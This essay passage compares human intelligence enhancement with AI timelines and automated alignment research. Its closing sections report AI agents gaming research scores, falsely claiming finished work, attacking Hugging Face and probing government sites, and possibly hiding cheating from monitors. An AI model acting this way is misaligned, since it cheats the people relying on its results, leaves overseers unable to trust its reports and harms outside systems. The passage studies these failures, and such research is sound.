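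Wide access to enhancement would make a power grab less likely. tsvibt argues that a few people can escape the majority's control if only they have a powerful technology, whereas the majority also grows stronger if everyone has it. But wide access also helps AI companies. Restricting enhancement to a small group of safety researchers gives alignment research its best chance of keeping up with AI capabilities, but it also concentrates power the most. The people running such a programme would have to decide whether misaligned AI or a power grab worries them more.

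A more obvious drawback of gradual enhancement is that it takes time. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think enhanced researchers could win a race against AI companies at any speed, and they want governments to shut the companies down first. In the model, a complete halt makes *c* zero, so alignment comes first however long it takes, provided researchers can solve it at all.

The halt would have to last for decades, though, and enhancement could make it harder to enforce. tsvibt compares enforcing it to preventing tax evasion and film piracy, where people keep finding ways round the rules. Governments would probably enforce a halt by controlling large data centres. That works only until somebody discovers how to build a dangerous AI with far fewer chips, and a generation of brilliant people with ordinary computers would be well placed to do so.

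## How much could intelligence be raised, and would it come in time?

A halt in AI development would have to last until the enhanced researchers were old enough to work, and then for as long as they needed to solve alignment. The length of the halt would depend mostly on the method of enhancement. The few methods already available raise intelligence only slightly, if at all, and the ones that might raise it a lot are still proposals.

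tsvibt, in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, sets a very high target. He wants many people seven standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ of 205. On a bell curve, about one person in a trillion would reach it. His summary table gives estimates for each method, and he warns repeatedly that he made the numbers up.

### Drugs and brain stimulation

Stimulants can help a tired person concentrate, but tsvibt doesn't expect them to make anyone much more intelligent. He dismisses drugs, brain training and better sleep as "weaksauce". He is less sure about magnetic stimulation of the brain, which might remove whatever is holding somebody back. But people already have days when they think as well as they can, and he suspects stimulation would only give them more of those.

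This is a guess, and a good trial could prove it wrong. According to *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification*, the difficulty is finding a good reason to think a method raises general intelligence at all. A drug might improve scores on the memory test used in the trial and do nothing else. If a method did raise general intelligence, researchers could probably develop it into a stronger one. Adults could take a drug straight away, so even one with a modest effect would have a great advantage over methods that start with an embryo.

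### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection already exists. A couple produces several embryos by IVF, a laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each, and the couple implants the one with the highest polygenic score. The expected gain in IQ, compared with implanting one of the embryos at random, is

15 × *E*(*n*) × √(*R*²/2)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. *E*(*n*) is the expected highest value among *n* random draws from a bell curve, measured in standard deviations above average. For ten draws it is 1.54. *R*² is the share of the variation in IQ between people that the score predicts. The formula halves *R*² because embryos from the same couple have about half as much genetic variation as unrelated people.

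If the score predicts 5% of the differences in IQ, choosing the best of ten embryos adds 15 × 1.54 × √(.05/2), or about 3.7 points. A score that predicted four times as much would only double the gain. Choosing from 100 embryos instead of ten would raise it by only about 60%.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, tested such calculations on real DNA. They randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men into 500 imaginary couples and simulated ten embryos for each couple. Their genetic score predicted 4.3% of the variation in the men's cognitive test results. Selecting the highest-scoring embryo raised expected IQ by about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five, the usual number from one IVF cycle.

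Earlier estimates were much higher. Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) estimated a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016). Karavani and colleagues point out that Shulman and Bostrom assumed a score that captured everything genes contribute to intelligence. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the upper limit at 9 points, based on an estimate that common genetic variants explain a third of the differences in test scores.

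The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev thinks that even this limit is too high. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, he uses a large study of siblings, which suggests that a perfect score based on common variants would predict 14% of the differences in IQ. The best of ten embryos would then gain 6 points. For comparison, when people take an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, their scores differ by 8 points on average.

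All these estimates fit the same formula, and they differ almost entirely in what they put in for *R*².

| Share of IQ differences predicted | Basis | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | A 5% score that loses half its power among siblings | 2.0 points | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 5% | Close to the score that Karavani and colleagues used | 2.8 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 14% | Gusev's limit, from siblings | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
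| 33% | Gwern's limit | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 50% | Equivalent to Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

### Why scores work less well within a family

Geneticists usually test a polygenic score on unrelated people, but parents choosing an embryo need it to distinguish between siblings. Such scores partly reflect ancestry and family background. Siblings share both, as Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* points out, so this part of the score can't help parents choose. For example, a variant that has no effect on the brain might be included in the score because it is common in a region with excellent schools, but all of a couple's embryos will grow up in the same region.

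This loss is in addition to the halving in the formula. Scores vary less among embryos from one couple than among unrelated people, and a given difference in score also predicts a smaller difference in intelligence.

*Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* measured the loss by testing how well differences in polygenic scores between fraternal twins predicted differences in their test results, using 3,306 pairs from England and Wales. About half of the scores' predictive power came from differences between families, according to a forum summary of the study. The loss may be larger for years of education. The historian Emily Merchant says in an article from UC Davis that the latest score predicts about 15% of the differences among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings.

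If a genetic score that predicted 5% of the variance in IQ predicted only half as much within families, the gain from selecting among ten embryos would fall from 3.7 points to 2.6. The gain falls by less than half because it is proportional to the square root of the variance predicted.

Scores should improve as geneticists study more people. Karavani and colleagues expected that, with a study of about ten million people, selecting among ten embryos would gain 7 points, though they did not allow for the scores being less accurate within families. Gusev's limit might also be too low, because it covers only common variants. Karavani and colleagues cite evidence that rare variants account for more than half of the variation in cognitive ability. Measurement error in intelligence tests also makes the genetic effect look smaller than it is. Gwern estimated that better tests would raise the share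 of variation that common variants explain from 33% to 44%.

Gusev's deeper worry is that nobody understands these scores very well. In one British study, the effects that genetic variants had on people's own intelligence correlated at −.59 with the effects the same variants seemed to have through their parents. Gusev doubts that the same genes really help a child directly and harm it through its parents. He thinks it more likely that something unknown is distorting the scores.

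### What parents would get in practice

A couple can rarely choose freely from ten embryos. By the age of 35, about 35% of a woman's embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes, and by 40 about 60% do, according to figures that Karavani and colleagues quote. Embryos that look healthy may also fail to produce a baby. Suppose each of ten embryos has a 50% chance of becoming a baby, and the parents try them in order from the highest score down until one succeeds. If the score explains 5% of the variance in IQ, the expected gain falls from 3.7 points to about 2.7.

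Parents will also care about traits other than intelligence. If they give equal weight to four unrelated traits, such as intelligence and resistance to three diseases, the gain in each is half what it would be if they selected for that trait alone. Selecting for IQ may have drawbacks too, because some of the variants that raise it also raise the risk of autism and anorexia.

The result for any one child is very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues give the example of average parents who use a score that predicts 15% of the differences in IQ to choose among ten embryos. Their child's expected IQ is 106, but it has about a one in four chance of being below 100. They also looked at height, which genes predict much better, in 28 families with almost ten grown children on average. The child with the highest polygenic score for height was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the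 siblings' average in five.

Some companies already sell this kind of test. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* describes one of them and notes that even an accurate score usually brings modest gains when there are few embryos to choose from. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that fertility clinics don't offer polygenic screening as standard care and that professional societies have warned it isn't ready. *Foretelling the Future* reports that most of the evidence still comes from models rather than from children.

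Laws on genetic testing of embryos vary widely. In 2019, Karavani and colleagues found that much of Europe allowed testing only when the risk of serious disease was high, and that Israel and China did not permit selection for traits. The United States did not regulate it. According to Live Science (2026), there is still no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be, and companies have little obligation to reveal which studies their tests rely on.

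Embryo selection could therefore produce a slightly brighter generation, but not researchers far beyond today's best. It would also reach few people at first. If one child in a hundred gained 3 IQ points, the number of people with an IQ above 160 would rise by just over 1%.

### Selecting over many generations in a laboratory

Breeders can change a trait far more by selecting in every generation than by selecting once. A human generation takes more than 20 years, but a laboratory might reduce that to months. Shulman first described the idea, called iterated embryo selection, in 2009. Scientists would choose the embryos with the highest scores, take stem cells from them and turn the cells into eggs and sperm. They would combine these to make new embryos, choose again, and implant an embryo only after many rounds. *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes Shulman and Bostrom's estimate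 that each round might take six months or less.

Choosing the best of ten siblings raises the polygenic score by 1.54/√2, or about 1.1 standard deviations. If later rounds worked as well as the first, nine rounds would raise it by ten standard deviations in under five years. tsvibt calculates that this should raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points, if the score predicts 12% of the differences in IQ, because such a score has a correlation of about one third with IQ. If half of the score's predictive power disappeared within families, the gain would be about 37 points.

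Fifty points would take a child of average parents to 150, which is exceptional but far below tsvibt's target of 205. More gifted parents, better genetic scores or more rounds of selection could raise it further. But nobody has ever had a genetic score close to ten standard deviations above the mean. Geneticists estimated each variant's effect in people with ordinary mixtures of variants, and those effects may not add up when thousands of favourable ones occur together. Any error in the score would also grow, since nine rounds of selection would raise everything the score measures, including traits unrelated to intelligence.

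Results from farm animal breeding are somewhat encouraging, but they also give reason for caution. According to Karavani and colleagues, breeders who use genetic scores owe most of their recent success to shorter generations, because they can judge a bull at birth instead of waiting to see how its offspring turn out. But breeding for growth and milk has also caused serious health problems in chickens and dairy cattle.

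tsvibt raises another theoretical objection, which he calls "Algernon's law". If evolution could easily have made people more intelligent but didn't, greater intelligence probably had some cost to survival or reproduction. He has several replies. A larger brain that needed more food would have been dangerous in a famine, for instance, but costs almost nothing today. Parents may also accept costs that evolution wouldn't, such as having a child who goes on to have fewer children.

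The main practical obstacle is that nobody can make healthy human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Cells carry chemical marks on their DNA that control which genes are active, and an embryo can't develop normally unless these marks are in the right state. tsvibt thinks getting the marks right is the main bottleneck for building a baby from a cell with a chosen genome. He says some methods might avoid this problem by using chromosomes from natural eggs, sperm or newly fertilised eggs, which already have the right marks.

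EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* quotes a median forecast of 2033, from the prediction site Metaculus, for the first birth of a child from such eggs or sperm. One birth would not prove that nine rounds of the process were safe. Scientists would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them. The public may also object. In three surveys, 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that attitudes to IVF were about as unfavourable before the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in 1978, and improved a lot afterwards.

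MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) suggested that iterated selection might be the only method, apart from running copies of human brains as software, with a large enough effect to change the odds of aligned AI. MIRI didn't know whether it would improve those odds.

### Editing embryos

Selection can only choose among the variants that the parents or donors carry, but editing could add others. In 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a court in China later sent him to prison. Nobody has edited an embryo to raise intelligence.

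A single genetic edit would raise IQ very little. Gwern calculates that the variant with the largest effect in a 2015 study changed IQ by about half a point. About half of all copies of that gene already have the better version, so editing one without first checking which version it has would gain a quarter of a point on average. Even if every variant had an effect that large, gaining 15 points would take at least 30 edits, and most variants have much smaller effects.

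Each edit can also damage the DNA. If 99% of edits went perfectly, an embryo with 100 edits would have a 37% chance of having no errors. Scientists could edit stem cells instead and discard the damaged ones, but nobody can yet turn a stem cell into something that could grow into a healthy baby.

### Changing adult brains

Denecke and Korpan argued in 2023 that adults might become significantly more intelligent by having genes in their brain cells edited. This would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and adults could consent to it. Yudkowsky and Soares include the argument in their list of research on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*.

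tsvibt puts an optimistic ceiling on the gain of two or three standard deviations, which is 30 to 45 points. Many of the genes that matter do their work while the brain is growing, so changing them at 30 would come too late. The treatment would also have to reach an enormous number of brain cells without damaging them, and some would miss out.

Patients with paralysis have used electrodes implanted in the brain to control computers. But tsvibt doesn't think connecting a healthy brain to a computer would help much with hard problems, because nobody knows how to write software that does something useful with a half-formed thought. He is more hopeful about connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, either between distant parts of one brain or between two people's brains.

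Current brain implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and tsvibt thinks a single brain would need over a million to gain much. If the number of connections doubled every three years, a hundredfold increase would take 20 years. The electrodes would also have to do much less damage, since they now kill more neurons than they record from. Two linked brains might need far fewer connections, perhaps only thousands, but tsvibt isn't sure that faster communication would make two people better at philosophy, since they can already talk.

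Running a copy of a human brain as software could in theory raise intelligence further than any of these methods, because a computer could speed the copy up or expand it. But researchers know little about the slower processes in neurons, which tsvibt thinks are essential to the kind of thinking that matters. A partial success might also help AI companies build the dangerous AI that enhancement is meant to prevent, and a copy with small errors might not share human values.

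### When the first enhanced researchers could start work

A child conceived in 2027 turns 22 in 2049. Some very gifted people do original work at 18, but that would save only four years. Research can speed up the invention of a method, and Yudkowsky and Soares think AI designed for biotechnology might help with that, but research can't make children grow up faster.

In the table, the ready date for repeated selection is five years after the 2033 forecast, to allow for laboratory work. The dates for editing and implants are my assumptions for the arithmetic, not forecasts. All three dates could be decades too early.

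| Method | Position in 2026 | Possible gain | Ready in | Researchers start in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and stimulation | Available | Probably little | Now | Now |
| Choosing among ten embryos | Available | About 3 to 6 points | 2027 | 2049 |
| Repeated selection | Proposal | About 35 to 50 points in theory | 2038 | 2060 |
| Editing embryos | Proposal for intelligence | Depends on the number of safe edits | 2035 | 2057 |
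| Editing adult brains | Proposal | 30 to 45 points at most | 2040 | 2042 |
| Brain implants | Medical use only | Unknown | 2045 | 2047 |

The method that can start next year raises intelligence the least. The methods that raise it a lot either take a decade longer or depend on treatments for adults that may never work.

### Would they arrive before dangerous AI?

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by more than 20 years, partly because forecasters mean different things by it.

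The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. The research organisation METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), found that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time. If the length kept doubling at that rate, by the second half of 2028 AI systems would complete tasks that take a person a year of full-time work. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The trend may not last, but it would have to slow enormously to leave time for a child to grow up first.

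In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, which collects forecasts from the public, expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. An AI could meet either definition without being able to kill anyone. The weaker kind has to pass tests such as holding a convincing conversation, doing school mathematics and learning an old video game, and the stronger kind also has to do things like assembling a model car.

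*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. It used a more demanding definition, which counts an AI only if it is better than nine out of ten professionals at every mostly non-physical job. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such an AI existed before 2100. If it did come, the experts' median year was 2050, while forecasters with an excellent record on other questions said 2047.

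If either Metaculus date is right, or if the AI Futures Project's trend holds, a child conceived in 2027 will start work at least 16 years too late. Editing adult brains would also come about ten years too late, even at the earliest date in the table, 2042. Only drugs could arrive in time, and nobody has shown that they would help.

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates imply only about a 40% chance of such an AI by 2050, half of the 80% chance by 2100. People selected as embryos in 2027 would therefore have about a 60% chance of starting work before such an AI existed. But their IQs would be only a few points higher, and they would still need time to solve the problem. The institute also thinks its median expert has been substantially underestimating recent progress.

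The event that matters here is the arrival of the first AI that could overpower humanity, and no definition matches it. An AI that was very good at hacking or at designing its own successors could overpower humanity while still being worse than most lawyers at law, so the danger could arrive well before the experts' date. It could also arrive later than the Metaculus dates, since passing tests is much easier than taking over the world.

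### How long a halt would have to last

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhancement can't outpace AI development. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that making people smarter than Einstein isn't a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that the plan can't work while AI development continues. Even if medical technology quickly produced brilliant adults, they don't think these people could solve alignment under the pressure of an arms race. They therefore want to halt AI development first and allow years or decades for the research. tsvibt likewise describes enhancement as a way out for a world that has already delayed AI for a while.

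If enhanced researchers needed 15 years to solve the problem, the halt's required length would depend on when dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived, as the table shows.

| Dangerous AI would arrive in | Adult editing from 2042 | Embryo selection from 2049 | Repeated selection from 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 29 years | 36 years | 47 years |
| 2032 | 25 years | 32 years | 43 years |
| 2050 | 7 years | 14 years | 25 years |

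The pauses of 2026 were much shorter. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after a group of its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In September, it again paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). These pauses show that a leading company will stop work when something goes wrong. But OpenAI stopped to fix particular faults, and a halt to allow time for human enhancement would have to continue for decades after such faults were fixed.

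Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower AI development and proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. These steps might gain some time, but he did not ask companies to stop. Semafor reported in February that his company, Anthropic, had dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. President Trump vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI. But the United States and China agreed that month to hold talks on very powerful AI, and any long halt would need both countries.

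A halt also has to survive every change of government and every new excuse to end it. If it had a 95% chance of surviving each year, it would have a 21% chance of lasting 30 years. At 98% a year, the chance would be 55%. Repeated selection would require the longest halt, and better computer chips and algorithms would make the halt harder to enforce each year.

tsvibt replies that delaying AI helps only "if you have an out". A world that stopped for 30 years without making anyone better at alignment might face the same problem at the end. This is a good reason to begin research on enhancement before a halt exists, since the slowest steps take the same time whenever they start. If an early start shortened the necessary halt from 30 years to 25, its chance of lasting long enough, at 95% a year, would rise from 21% to 28%.

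## Could training or AI assistance do the same job sooner?

A child conceived next year won't do research before the late 2040s, but a researcher can take a course this month and probably already uses an AI system every day. If poor judgement holds alignment back more than low IQ does, training or AI assistance might help sooner by improving researchers' judgement.

Muehlhauser raised this possibility in 2013, when he asked whether training could make people more rational and better at philosophy than someone at the 95th percentile of LessWrong readers. He hoped that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches thinking techniques at workshops, would find out once it had grown.

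### Training people to avoid biases

A single training session can reduce some biases for months. In 2015 the psychologist Carey Morewedge and his colleagues had people play a computer game. The game led them to make errors such as anchoring (sticking too close to the first number they see), then explained their mistakes. The players' bias fell by about a third immediately and was still about a quarter lower two or three months later. People who watched an instructional video instead improved less.

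These tests covered the same biases as the game. In 2019 Morewedge and two colleagues tested whether the training had an effect when nothing reminded people of it. They gave 290 graduate students a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Students who had already taken the training were less likely to choose the disastrous option, which looked attractive only to someone who searched the data for evidence to support it.

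The Good Judgment Project, the forecasting tournament described earlier, provides the best evidence that training carries over to new problems. It gave randomly chosen volunteers less than an hour of training in probability and common biases. Their forecasts of real events over the following year were 6% to 11% more accurate than those of untrained volunteers, which is a small gain but took little training to achieve.

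None of these trials shows that training makes people fairer to evidence against their own convictions. People can unlearn the habit of looking for data that fit a hypothesis when they have no stake in the answer, but a researcher who has spent six years on a method has a lot to lose if it turns out not to work.

CFAR measured a broader set of outcomes by surveying people before a workshop and again about a year later. In 2015 it reported modest improvements in traits such as well-being and emotional stability. The survey relied mostly on people's descriptions of themselves and had no control group. People often sign up for a workshop when they already want to change their lives, so some might have improved without it. The survey also can't show whether they became better at finding flaws in an argument, so it doesn't answer Muehlhauser's question.

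### Training people to notice their mistakes

Other trials have tried to improve metacognition directly. *Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues) combined 46 articles with 5,618 participants. Overall, trained people scored 0.585 standard deviations higher than untrained people (*g* = 0.585), which would put the average trained person ahead of about 72% of untrained people.

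The effect was 0.62 for metacognitive efficiency and 0.33 for sensitivity, which isn't adjusted for how good people are at the task. For comparison, if the whole correlation between intelligence and rational thinking were causal, 15 extra IQ points would raise rational thinking by about half a standard deviation. On these figures, a few weeks of training could improve self-monitoring as much as a large increase in IQ might improve rational thinking.

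There are several reasons to doubt that it would. The analysis is a preprint that no journal had reviewed, and some of its trials weren't randomised. The trials' results also differ. Zhai and colleagues cite one in which eight days of training improved people's efficiency even on types of task they hadn't practised. In another, three days of training in visual perception didn't make people's confidence more accurate. Nine months of mindfulness training didn't improve people's judgement of their own perception, and in one study a meditation exercise reduced efficiency.

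The results depended on whether people received feedback, but not on how long they trained. This is a problem for alignment because researchers lack feedback. They could practise on old problems whose answers are known, but the training would then have to transfer to designs for a kind of AI that nobody has built. It is encouraging that an eight-day course in judging pictures carried over to judging memories, but those two tasks are much more alike than old problems and new AI designs are.

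Training could still be worthwhile because it costs very little, and a researcher who benefits from it can apply it the following week. It could also help enhanced researchers, who will need to learn the same things.

### Better answers, but not better self-knowledge

AI assistance is also a form of amplification, if what matters is the quality of the work that a person and a machine produce together. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They got about 13 right, three more than people in an earlier study who had worked without AI, but they typically thought they had got about 17.

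A second study of 452 people, which included a comparison group without AI and paid people for judging themselves accurately, produced the same pattern. People also misjudge their results on such tests when they work without AI, so the four-point error doesn't prove that AI made their self-knowledge worse. It does show that people's answers improved without their self-assessments becoming accurate.

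People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that such knowledge may be too technical to help people work well with AI. Alignment researchers know more about AI than almost anyone, but they shouldn't assume that this protects them from misjudging their own performance when they use it.

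AI may also remove the clues that people use to judge their own ability. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that a novice's essay usually reads like one, which gives the writer a clue to their own skill. With AI, the essay can look like an expert's although the writer has learned nothing. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), people who routinely hand their thinking to AI and seldom check their own understanding show small to moderate declines in the accuracy of their judgements. The review suggests that instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally makes people stop and check.

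People may not notice how often they ask AI for help. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI on 33% of a set of simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56. When people could actually choose, they used it on 47%, and it saved them no measurable time or effort.

Better design can reduce some of these problems. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), Maier, Schwabe and colleagues had 704 people practise fractions and then take a test without help. Most practised with an AI assistant that gave full solutions only on request. Some also saw messages between problems about how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their learning. The messages cut the odds of requesting a full solution by about half and raised the odds of a right answer on the test by 51%, which would lift a score of 60% to about 69%. Rewarding people with points for doing more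 of the work themselves made no detectable difference. The groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they judged their own ability, so the messages changed people's behaviour more than their self-knowledge.

AI systems that signal when they are likely to be wrong may help more. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave 110 people advice from simulated AIs that differed in how well their confidence tracked their correctness. The second column of the table shows how often such an AI would be more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one. At 50%, its confidence is useless.

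| AI's accuracy | How well its confidence separates right from wrong | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

The AI in the last row was right less often than the one in the first row, but it was much more useful, because people could tell when to ignore it. Each row covers only 21 to 23 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. An alignment team would benefit a great deal from an AI adviser like the one in the last row. But people can only learn that an AI's confidence is reliable by comparing it with many known answers, and nobody has those for superintelligent AI.

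### AI systems that do alignment research

Anthropic has gone further and had AI systems do the research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave them a problem that resembles humans supervising an AI more intelligent than they are. A weak AI model labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the stronger model to do as well as it would have with correct labels.

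The score is the share of the gap that a method closes. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong one would get 80% if it learned from correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 70% has a score of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could run experiments and share their findings, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. The comparison favors the AI because the nine agents worked for 800 hours in total and could submit unlimited attempts for scoring. Still, the extra hours alone can't easily explain such a large gap.

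The agents' methods worked less well outside the original experiment. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on computer code, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. The researchers also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system and found no significant improvement.

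The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some ran the code they were supposed to assess to see whether it worked. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct answers. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), dealt with more realistic problems. It covered ten kinds of misbehaviour that existing tests can measure, including deception, helping with harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to retrain a small AI model. A method had to improve the scores on three to five tests without making the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

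The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours retraining an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The retrained model scored 65% on a set of simulated conversations covering the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training.

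For the human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each. The agents overtook the best human idea on every problem, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try again after each failure. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good but luck gave their scores a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

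Another of their results bears more closely on enhancement. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two sets did about equally well. On problems like these, a brilliant human idea seems to add little to a large number of cheap attempts. An agent costs about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and none of the methods they reported came from it. Most of the cheating agents had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. The count includes only the cheating that monitoring detected, and the researchers warn that future agents might try harder to hide it. They also haven't tested whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*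 notes the same limit.

### Why a good score doesn't settle the hard problems

In both studies, a computer could check within hours whether a method had worked. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation and that most alignment problems are far less suited to it. A test can count how often a small model makes false statements under pressure, but not how often a superintelligent AI would turn on its makers once it could win.

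People have to judge that from indirect evidence. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make mistakes in this work that are harder to catch than human ones, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, so the errors that survive training tend to be the ones people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher probably wouldn't, so a human reviewer might not look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test", which would reveal to the AI under study that it was being tested.

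Suppose AI agents had written the 1,000 designs for an aligned AI that the team reviewed, and years of training on human approval had made the flawed designs so persuasive that the team accepted 60% of them instead of 20%. The team would accept 45 sound designs and 570 flawed ones, so the share of accepted designs that were sound would fall from 19% to 7%. That share would stay the same even if the agents produced ten times as many designs.

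AI could also improve the reviewing. If an AI reviewer caught nine out of ten of the flawed designs that the human team would have accepted, and rejected no sound ones, the share of accepted designs that are sound would rise from the original 19% to 70%. But the reviewer would have to catch flaws that people miss, and one trained on the same people's approval might miss them too.

There is evidence that today's AI systems sometimes misreport their own work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. People can catch this easily when the program doesn't run, but it is harder to catch a misleading argument about whether the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a much larger one.

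Automation may also speed up AI more than alignment, for the same reason. Researchers who make AI more powerful can usually measure their success. In the earlier example, alignment needs 60 years and dangerous AI needs 30. Suppose that AI agents make all measurable work ten times faster, and that such work makes up 80% of AI research but only half of alignment research. Dangerous AI would then arrive in about eight years and alignment in 33. The fractions are invented, but Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment could improve more slowly than ability. The worst misbehaviour may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, so each experiment would take much longer than their 30-minute training runs.

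### Handing the problem to AI

Supporters of automation can point out that it already exists. Companies can run thousands of agents at once, while nobody can copy an enhanced researcher, and each new model makes the agents better. If dangerous AI comes by 2032 and nobody halts its development, AI assistance and training are the only kinds of amplification that can arrive in time.

They also don't propose to give AI the hardest questions straight away. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, wants to start with experimental work that people can check. AI agents would do a huge amount of this work, much of it to develop better ways of checking, such as detecting hidden goals or predicting how an AI will behave in new situations. People could then use those methods to assess work they couldn't assess before. Wen and colleagues similarly hope that if a strong AI can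 learn well from a weak supervisor, humans might be able to train agents to do research that humans are bad at judging.

In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the plan to have AI solve alignment would fail. An AI able to solve a deep problem that defeats the best human researchers would be intelligent enough to be dangerous, so people would need to have aligned it already. They also argue that people don't know how to train an AI to be good only at alignment, because there are no correct answers to train it on, and that people couldn't tell whether a solution it proposed was safe. In their view, researchers turn to AI because they don't feel able to solve the problem themselves, which leaves them poorly placed to check its work.

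The best answer to this is that checking is often much easier than inventing. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them. How dangerous an AI is also depends on what it can access, not just how clever it is. An agent that can only propose experiments to a closely watched system has fewer chances to do harm than one with internet access. The work also doesn't require a single genius, since many agents of roughly human ability could each do a part that people understand.

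Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the methods were easy to verify because they were simple and came with a score. Wen and colleagues expect AI to produce ideas that are hard to verify if developers reward only results, a possibility Anthropic calls "alien science". A computer can check a mathematical proof, but somebody still has to judge whether the proof's assumptions describe the AI a company is about to release. The plan to have each generation of AI help align the next also has to work many times in a row. If each of ten steps had an independent 95% chance of going well, all ten would go well only about 60% of the time.

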